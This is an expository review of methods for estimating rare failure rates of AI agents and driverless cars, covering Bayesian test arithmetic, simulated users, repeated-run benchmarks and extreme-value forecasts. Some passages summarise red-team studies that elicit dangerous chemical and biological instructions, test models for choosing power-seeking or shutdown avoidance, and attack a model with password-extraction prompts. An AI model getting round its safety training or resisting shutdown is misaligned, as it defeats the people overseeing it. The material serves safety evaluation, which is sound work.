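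If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior contains only two possibilities. With probability θ, the car just meets its engineering goal, a failure rate of ε. Otherwise its rate is just above p, the highest acceptable rate. After n miles without a failure, the odds that the car meets its goal are θ/(1 − θ) multiplied by about e^(n(p − ε)). An assessor who is 90% confident before the test starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. If p is the death rate for human drivers, this takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence needs 476 million.

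By the same formula, a developer who is 90% sure that its agent fails at most once in 100 million tasks would need the agent to complete about 755,000 tasks without a failure, rather than 3 million, to be 95% sure that its failure rate is below one in a million.

Less testing is needed because the calculation starts from 90% confidence. The test only halves the remaining doubt, from 10% to 5%, so the final confidence is unfounded if the initial confidence was. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from verifying safety systems simple enough for conventional methods. Some agents have comparable parts, such as a permission system that prevents them from deleting files, but the language model that chooses the actions is much harder to verify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, acknowledges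 that showing extremely low failure rates would still require very strong prior beliefs.

The method also becomes much stricter once failures occur. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, with 43 deaths, the method required 79 billion miles to support a claim that the classical calculation supports after 5 billion.

The least favourable prior for testing whether the failure rate is below a limit is different from the one for estimating the average failure rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies.

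Incomplete records can have a similar effect. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a coarse log may record only that it failed. They found that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic claims even when they try to use the data conservatively. An agent's log may be just as coarse if it records a needless question to the user and a deleted database only as failed tasks.

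### Updates and lost evidence

On a strict view, test results are evidence only about the version tested. Each new version then has to be tested from scratch, so frequent updates limit how low a failure rate testing can show. A developer who runs 10,000 test tasks a day and replaces the model every three months can collect about 900,000 failure-free tasks per version. At best, that supports the claim that the failure rate is below one in 300,000.

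Most developers would find this too strict, since they expect a new version to be at least as good as the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing the new version needs, depending on how confident the assessor is in that expectation. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than the old version needed.

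The figure is as high as 170 million, even though the assessor now has more evidence than at the start, because the assessor is less sure of the new version. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old. An assessor with separate grounds for trusting the new version might find it easier to assess it afresh. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city, and could apply when an agent reaches a new group of users.

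A repair also counts as an update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, so only another long run without failure can show that the repair worked. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) adds system prompts, filters and request routing to the list of relevant changes. Routing matters because requests can be misrouted, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

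A developer can limit the damage by releasing a version in stages, so that each stage without failures helps to justify a larger one. Salako and Muhammad describe such a method by Bishop and colleagues for driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests that a cautious release would be slow, because the next stage has a 95% chance of also being free of failures only if it includes no more than one-nineteenth as many uses as all the earlier stages together. If the developer updates the version partway through, some or all of that record might no longer apply.

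### Tests that do not match real use

The rule of three assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real use. In such a sample, situations that nobody has thought of turn up as often as they do in use, so the bound covers them too. But if testers leave out a kind of task, other tests cannot show how often the agent fails at it. Suppose users walk away in the middle of one task in 1,000, and the tests never include this situation. The agent might fail at all of these tasks, so the developer cannot claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 even after a billion tests without a failure.

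If a test includes a kind of task but underrepresents it, the bound on the failure rate is looser. When some tasks are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, the developer can claim only a bound of 30/n instead of 3/n. Even ordinary differences in use can change the success rate a lot. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone who asks both kinds of question could see a success rate anywhere between the two, depending on the mix.

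Zhao distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail. Developers need both, but they can't infer much about the failure rate from the number of faults they have repaired. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure in 50 years of use, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

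Repeated tests can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose 10,000 test tasks consist of 100 scenarios, each run 100 times. If the agent always passes or always fails a given scenario, the developer has only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.03%. Faults that affect all users at once are even harder to rule out. The shared fault in the earlier example occurs on one day in 200,000, so the relevant sample size is the number of days tested. The developer would need 600,000 fault-free days, however many tasks it ran per day.

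If a person approved each action during a trial and rejected the bad ones, a clean record is partly evidence of that person's care. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that such a trial doesn't measure the failure rate without a reviewer, which is what the operator needs to know.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Developers can run fewer tests by sampling only the tasks in which a failure could occur. Suppose only one task in 1,000 involves deleting anything, and the agent cannot wipe a customer's files during any other task. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen deletion tasks, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 for those tasks, and therefore one in a million overall. A random sample of all tasks would have to be a thousand times larger to support the same claim. Importance sampling is a more general version of this method, which tests failure-prone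 cases more often than they occur in use and then reweights the results.

Such methods can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed, but they require information about where the failures are. In the deletion example, the developer must be right that the other 999 tasks are safe. An engineer may be able to confirm this by checking the agent's permissions. If a failure comes from an edge case that nobody has imagined, the developer would not know which tasks to sample more often.

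## Controlled experiments: unusual partners, rewording and repeated runs

A developer who doesn't know where an agent fails can still invent awkward situations and test it in them. In a controlled experiment, the developer changes one thing, such as the partner's behaviour or the wording of a request, and keeps everything else the same. This can show how well an agent copes with a situation that a random sample would almost never contain, though not how often that situation arises in use.

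### Awkward situations in a cooking game

Knott and colleagues ran their tests in a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game. The two players earn 20 points for each soup they serve and no points for anything else.

Some tests put the agent in an unusual state, where the right move hardly depends on the partner. For example, the agent might start with an object it has no use for and should put down. Other tests use an unusual partner, such as one who insists on delivering a soup along a path that the agent is blocking, so the agent has to step aside. In the remaining tests, which require memory, the partner stands still, like the absent player in the introduction, or moves at random, and the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

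A trained agent's behaviour can change with irrelevant details, such as where a plate lies, so each test had several starting positions. The agent's score was the share of 50 runs in which it did the right thing. Knott and colleagues developed the method in kitchens from earlier research, then designed four new kitchens in case it only suited the old ones. One had a corridor too narrow for two players, and another was a large open room. In the third, the players had to share a route through the centre, and in the fourth they had to work around pots placed there.

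An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can give it, so its training partners were programs too. One kind, the imitator, had learned to copy recorded games between people. The other, a hand-written planner, listed the jobs to be done and picked one, and it had adjustable human weaknesses such as hesitation. Knott and colleagues compared agents trained with a single partner with agents trained with a group. They also compared agents that always began at the normal start of the game with agents that began from situations taken from the recorded games.

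No trained agent scored above 65%. The hand-written planner, at its most capable settings, scored 86% on unusual states, 95% on unusual partners and 75% on the memory tests, so the tests were passable. But the planner keeps no record of its partner's behaviour, and uses the past only to make a random move when it has been stuck for a while. Since it still scored 75% on the memory tests, a good score on them is weak evidence that an agent has noticed its partner's absence.

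The imitators scored much worse, at 21%, 45% and 29%, when Knott and colleagues gave them the same tests. Each had learned from only some of the roughly 30 games recorded per kitchen, and such programs tend to behave like people only in situations similar to those in the recordings. An agent that practises with an imitator may therefore learn little about how people behave when something odd happens.

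Starting training from varied situations raised the test scores in almost every comparison. But the average reward stayed level for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners, so a developer who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to use the method.

Average reward could also overstate robustness. Agents trained with a mixed group of imitators and planners earned more than agents trained with imitators alone, but did about equally well on the tests. Knott and colleagues think this is because the 20 partners used to measure average reward were themselves half imitators and half planners. All of the gain in reward also came from the kitchen with the narrow corridor. They consider their conclusions about training methods preliminary, which seems right, since they could only guess why groups of imitators helped and groups of planners mostly didn't.

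The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method raises a question that also applies to current agents, which is how often the edge cases occur. A test score is the chance of success once an edge case has occurred. Suppose an agent fails 40% of the tests with an absent partner. If partners leave in one game in 1,000, this fault spoils one game in 2,500. If they leave in one game in 20, it spoils one in 50. The experiment provides the 40%, but the developer has to find out elsewhere how often partners leave.

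### Simulated people and real people

Knott and colleagues first tried testing their agents with real people. Human play varied so much that they could learn little without huge samples, which is partly why they turned to designed tests. Developers of language-model agents have the same difficulty, and many use simulated users instead.

In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024, an agent handles requests for an airline or an online shop. The agent has to follow written policies and can look up and change records in a database. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and a program then checks whether the database has ended up in the right state.

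In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people and kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same. Three separate groups of people worked through the tasks, so the researchers could compare the gap between people and simulated customers with the ordinary differences between groups of people.

The 31 language models tested as simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They tended to give all the relevant details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human users, compared with 93 for people. More capable models were not consistently better at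 playing a customer.

Simulators and people differed less in their outcomes than in how they talked. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates within each group. For the simulators in their main comparison, the typical gap from the human result was between 10 and 22 percentage points, compared with 8 points between groups of people. A simulator that talks nothing like a customer can still give a fair idea of how often the agent will succeed, at least to the nearest ten points or so.

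The study paid participants to play customers from written instructions, and a real customer whose own flight is at stake might behave differently. The pass-or-fail results were also only weakly related to participants' ratings of the service, so some of the conversations counted as successes were probably unpleasant.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the errors depend on the difficulty of the task. They ran τ-bench's shop tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then gave people three tasks from each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. American participants succeeded 31% of the time on tasks that had always failed in simulation, but only 39% of the time on tasks that had succeeded in three of the five runs.

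Part of the first result may come from how the tasks were chosen. A task that succeeds 20% of the time still has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks that always failed probably did so by chance. The shortfall on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, though there were only three tasks per level.

Over all six levels, the success rate was 45% with American participants and, by construction, 50% in simulation. The two averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled. A developer who checked a simulator only against the overall success rate could easily miss these errors.

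The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate across all the shop tasks ranged from 67% to 76%. A new version of an agent could therefore appear to improve by nine percentage points only because its developer had switched to an easier simulated customer.

The agent's success also varied among real users. It succeeded in 51% of tasks with White speakers of Standard American English and 39% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52% and 33%, though the second group had only 22 members. Simulated users predicted the results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test that relied on them would have been least accurate for the people the agent served worst. Differences between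 young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were small enough to be due to chance.

Some experiments leave out the user. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 patient questions. They rated 5% of the answers from Claude as unsafe, and 13% of those from GPT-4o and Llama 3. A physician can recognise a dangerous answer that an automatic check would miss. But a patient might ignore the advice, misread a good answer, or ask another question that prompts a correction, so the share of unsafe answers could be higher or lower than the share of patients who come to harm.

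### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even with the same user and the same request, a language-model agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k and pass^k is s^k. The formula for pass^k is the same as the earlier one for completing N tasks without a failure.

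Benchmarks average these values over many tasks, and the result depends heavily on how failures are spread:

| An agent with 90% average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | practically 100% | 43% |
| Nine tenths of tasks always succeed and one tenth always fail | 90% | 90% |

Every other agent with 90% average success has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%. It can't exceed 90% because s^8 is never larger than s, and it can't fall below 43% because the curve of s^8 bends upwards, so spreading the success rates out around 90% can only raise the average of s^8.

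High pass@k is useful when good results can be recognised and bad attempts do no damage, as when a program checks candidate proofs. It is of little use in customer service, where a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong amount, so pass^k is more relevant for that kind of work.

Suppose an agent succeeds in c out of n runs of a task. The standard estimate of pass^k is the chance that k of those runs, drawn at random without replacement, are all successes. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four runs, and five of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut is too high on average. The standard method can't estimate pass^k when k is larger than n, so a handful of runs can't directly show how an agent would do over a thousand.

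### Rewording, faults and severity

Rabanser and colleagues used repeated runs to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents built on these models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Since nearly half the tasks in a popular benchmark can be faulty, a measured failure rate of a few per cent may come largely from errors in the tasks.

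Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. It then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with simulated technical faults, and with changes to the data format. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Their main finding is that over two years of releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, the share of tasks completed. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on some runs but not others. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order.

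How surprising this is depends on the definition of consistency. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, but one failure reduces the score to 0.36 and two reduce it to 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, so when a better model starts to solve a task that its predecessor always failed, consistency on that task usually falls. The metric is meant to be independent of accuracy, so agents can fail less often even while their consistency improves slowly. This definition may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

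The robustness scores have a different limitation. Each is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. If rewording the instructions reduces an agent's accuracy from 99% to 98%, its robustness score is still about 0.99, but the agent fails twice as often, which is what matters to a company with millions of users.

Rewording the tasks caused more trouble than technical faults did. GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most of the leading models handled these well on τ-bench, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline task has only a few valid sequences of actions, whereas a slightly misread question can send a web search in the wrong direction. The rewordings were not always neutral. One published example, based on a question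 about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, names Paris and so gives away the first step.

Most models scored close to the maximum for handling technical faults, but the test was fairly mild. The experimenters introduced a fault, such as a timeout, into 20% of the agent's calls to its tools. According to their published pseudocode, the testing software retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. About one fault in ten would remain after the retries, so the agent would have to deal with a fault in roughly 2% of its calls.

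Predictability matters because an agent that can tell when it has probably failed can ask a person to check. After each task, the experimenters asked the agent how confident it was in its result. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate than that of earlier models, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have improved their success rate even modestly by leaving out the tasks they were least sure of. This is a bad sign for any plan to give agents more autonomy on the assumption that they will call for help when they need it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy.

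The severity score covers runs in which the agent broke a rule, for example by charging the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity. A language model rates each violation from the run's record as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The worst violation sets the run's weight. The overall measure of risk is the average weight of runs with a violation, multiplied by the share of runs that have one. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

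These weights are too close together to reflect real losses. An agent that commits a minor violation in four runs out of 1,000 gets the same risk score as one that commits a severe violation in one run out of 1,000. Few companies would consider the two equally risky if the severe violation were deleting a production database, as in one incident the paper cites. A wider range of weights would help, though someone would still have to decide how many wrong refunds are as bad as one lost database.

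Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A language model rated safety, and the choice of metrics was partly subjective. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' outputs where possible, so agents run with normal settings may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

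### Sixteen correct answers in a row

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) combined repetition with rewording. Their benchmark has 544 questions meant to be easy for people, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill with small changes to the names, layout or order. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question six times without tools. These were single questions rather than agent tasks, so the results describe the models that agents run on.

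The strictest measure is the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 right for only 86% of families on average. The last column below shows the expected result if every answer had the same independent risk of error.

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if every answer were equally risky |
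|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All the models did far better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose chance of a correct answer was 97.8% with one try and 97.9% with four, so asking again almost never helped. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

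Rephrasing a question was more useful than repeating it. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, and in most of the families where one of the better models made errors, all its errors were on a single question. A test with only one version of each request can therefore miss a failure that a user would trigger with a trivial change.

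However, different models often failed the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The models gave 11 wrong answers to the family's other three questions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that the question was unambiguous. A company that switched providers after such a failure would probably see it again, and a second model checking the first might well make the same mistake.

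The absolute failure rates are a poor guide to failure rates in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that were hard for models. They kept a question only if at least one of a small panel of models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Many families then had a surplus version, and the researchers usually dropped the one that models found easiest. This selection is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it inflates the failure rates by an unknown amount. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were written, so the questions were not chosen for those models' own mistakes.

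The questions were also less easy for people than the title suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, and people answered 91% of the remaining questions correctly. The best models did better than that on a single try. People worked without calculators and answered only once, so nobody knows how many of them would get 16 in a row. The reliability gap is a real weakness of the models, but people may have it too.

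People and models found different things hard. People made more mistakes in logic and arithmetic than in looking at pictures, while errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning time helped models much more with text than with images. When reasoning effort was cut from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 points on visual ones. If the same is true of agents, those that work by looking at a screen may keep making elementary mistakes even when given more time to reason.

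The results also depended on what counted as a failure. Kelly and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a failure because none of the questions was harmful. If they had counted refusals and other missing answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5's score would have risen from 63.0% to 67.4%. Whether an unnecessary refusal is as bad as a wrong answer depends on what the user wanted the answer for.

### Failures per hundred and failures per million

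These experiments can detect failures that happen a few times in a hundred attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, each model gave 3,264 answers. If a model had got them all right, and the answers had been independent and typical of real use, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 1,100. At that rate, the agent in the running example, which does 50 million tasks a day, could still fail 46,000 times a day. Models often give the same answer to the same question, so it would be safer to count only the 544 different questions, which gives a limit of one in 181. The same reasoning gives a limit of about one in nine for the 26 airline tasks.

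A test of this size also can't rank agents that rarely fail. Suppose one agent fails once in 100,000 tasks and another once in a million. Both would most likely get a perfect score on 3,264 questions, although the first would fail 500 times a day in use and the second 50 times.

Designed tests can do better for a known edge case, using the same arithmetic as the deletion tests in the previous section. Suppose users disappear in one task in 10,000, and the agent might respond by deleting their records. If it handles 300 staged disappearances correctly, the developer can claim that this failure happens in fewer than one in a million tasks overall. This only works if the staged disappearances resemble real ones, which is doubtful when the simulated users are as cooperative as those Zhou and colleagues studied. The developer also needs records of real use to know how often users disappear.

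Even then, the result covers only one edge case. If there are 1,000 unrelated edge cases and each adds one failure per million tasks, the agent fails once in every 1,000 tasks, or 50,000 times a day. A large developer could run the 300,000 tests needed to stage each case 300 times, but it would first have to identify all 1,000 cases.

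## Forecasting studies: estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Forecasting methods try to estimate how often a model will fail in ways that rarely or never appear in tests of a practical size. They use information beyond the number of passes and failures, such as how close the model came to failing.

A one-in-a-million failure can be rare for two reasons. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each task. Or it might always fail on one task in a million and never on the rest. In the first case, the developer can try to measure that tiny probability on any task. In the second, almost every task will look safe no matter how often the developer repeats it. Real failures are usually a mixture of the two, and the methods differ in which kind they handle.

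### Early work on very small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that depend entirely on the input, because their models always chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). They asked how often random text from a specified source, such as a string of Spanish words, would make the model produce a particular token.

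Wu and Hilton used models with only one, two or four layers, so they could find the correct probabilities by brute force. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs from each source through each model and picked tokens that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the token at all.

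Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Importance sampling draws inputs from a source altered to make the token more likely, then corrects for the alteration. Activation extrapolation works even if the token never appears in the samples. Just before a model picks a token, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Wu and Hilton split each list into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. They calculated what share of these would have produced the token.

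Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. Recombining the two parts is valid only if they vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the procedure guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so the estimates can be biased.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to an input. Hashes behave like random numbers, so it is easy to estimate how often a given hash occurs without finding an input that produces it. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic kind of failure, since the failures people worry about involve long stretches of text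 or a series of actions.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues applied extrapolation to full-sized models and more realistic queries. Their method starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a given query shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A developer can estimate this probability by repeating the query many times. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the developer can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word.

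Two queries with elicitation probabilities of 1% and 0.001% will both usually pass a single test, but the first is a thousand times as likely to produce the failure. Measuring these probabilities can therefore show how risk varies between queries, and in particular how quickly it rises towards the riskiest ones, even when no failure appears in the test.

To extend this rise beyond the test set, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score is about −1.9 when p is 0.1%, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. It grows without limit as p approaches 100%, so a forecast made on this scale never gives a probability above 100%.

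Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line as the score rises:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Now let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The developer fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, chooses a larger n, and converts the resulting score Q back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

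Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries fails 0.1% of the time and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. These are 10^(−3) and 10^(−2), so making n ten times larger has reduced the exponent from 3 to 2, or by a third. On the straight line, every further factor of ten reduces it by another third:

| Riskiest query in | Exponent | Predicted elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
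| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1 million | 0.59 | 26% |
| 50 million | 0.30 | 50% |

The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed. With these numbers, it would give 98% for the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries instead of the 1% used in the fit.

If the agent in the running example followed this line, the riskiest of its 50 million daily tasks would fail about half the time. This figure is a poor guide to the total number of failures. Adding up the probabilities along the line gives about 2,500 failures a day from the riskiest 1% of tasks, and fewer than 100 of these come from the riskiest 1 in 100,000. The many moderately risky tasks therefore matter more for the expected number of accidents. The worst query matters most when somebody can find and reuse it, as with a request that gets around a model's safety training.

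The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. One of them, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is straight on this scale. The theory doesn't determine which family elicitation probabilities belong to. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models' errors fall as training increases, so the main support for the choice is how well it works.

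### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. In those experiments they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job.

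For comparison, they used a simpler log-normal method, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and estimates the tail from their average and spread. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| What the method had to forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one exact harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
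| Share of queries that often draw out a key harmful word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The straight line did better throughout than the log-normal method, presumably because the latter depends mainly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones. The log-normal method was also more dangerous to rely on because it underestimated the highest risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

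An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small, averaging under two percentage points, because a model rarely produces any one exact sentence. But a forecast this uncertain would be of limited help to a developer who wants to know whether a failure will happen ten times a year or 10,000 times.

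Harmful answers can also be worded in many ways, so in a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues checked answers for a key word rather than one exact sentence. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was off by 17 percentage points on average. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half. The experiment needed at least a million answers, so the method reduces the number of queries needed but not necessarily the amount of computing.

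In these experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the line would extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require a test of that size. They also drew both sets from the same source, so the results show how well the method handles more queries, but not how well it handles a different mix of queries.

### Kinds of query that the test missed

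A small test can differ from a large deployment even when both draw queries from the same source. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind. A test of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million queries will include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line through them describes only those queries.

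Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts could be badly wrong on real prompts. They used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older versions of ChatGPT, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The straight line underestimated the highest risk for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave an estimate about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as many prompts.

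They also worked out where the forecast errors come from. The usual way of placing the highest test scores on the graph makes the fitted line slightly too steep, so forecasts tend to be too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test missed a risky kind of query, the forecast is too low, and a better formula can't correct this if the ordinary queries contain no information about the rare ones.

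Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures follow the line. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. The test prompts usually included none of the strongest attacks, while the larger set of prompts usually included at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the model much less likely to reveal the password. In another experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many traps, and training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14.

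Such training can also make forecasts more accurate by making the model worse. In a version without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version blocks changes that would improve accuracy by raising a risk score. The training still relies on examples of the rare kinds of query, so it offers little protection against an edge case that nobody has collected.

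### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

Angell and colleagues studied the other kind of rarity, in which a fixed query leads to a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. They used importance sampling, but altered the model instead of the inputs. They sampled answers from a version that fails more often, then weighted each answer to correct for the change.

Suppose a model can respond to a request with a refusal or one of two harmful answers, A and B. It gives A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, so its total chance of a harmful answer is one in 10,000. The developer doesn't know this total, but can calculate how likely the model was to produce the exact text of any answer that appears.

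Suppose the altered version gives A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time. A sample of 100 answers will contain about 30 As and 20 Bs. Each A gets a weight of 0.00008/0.3, or about 0.00027, and each B a weight of 0.00002/0.2, or 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take 10,000 answers on average to produce one failure.

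The altered version has to produce all the important kinds of failure. If it never produced B, the estimate would settle at 0.00008, with no sign that anything was missing. If it produced B extremely rarely, most estimates would be too low and an occasional one would be far too high, because a single B would have a very large weight. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping the altered version fairly close to the original and using a statistical criterion to choose among many possible alterations.

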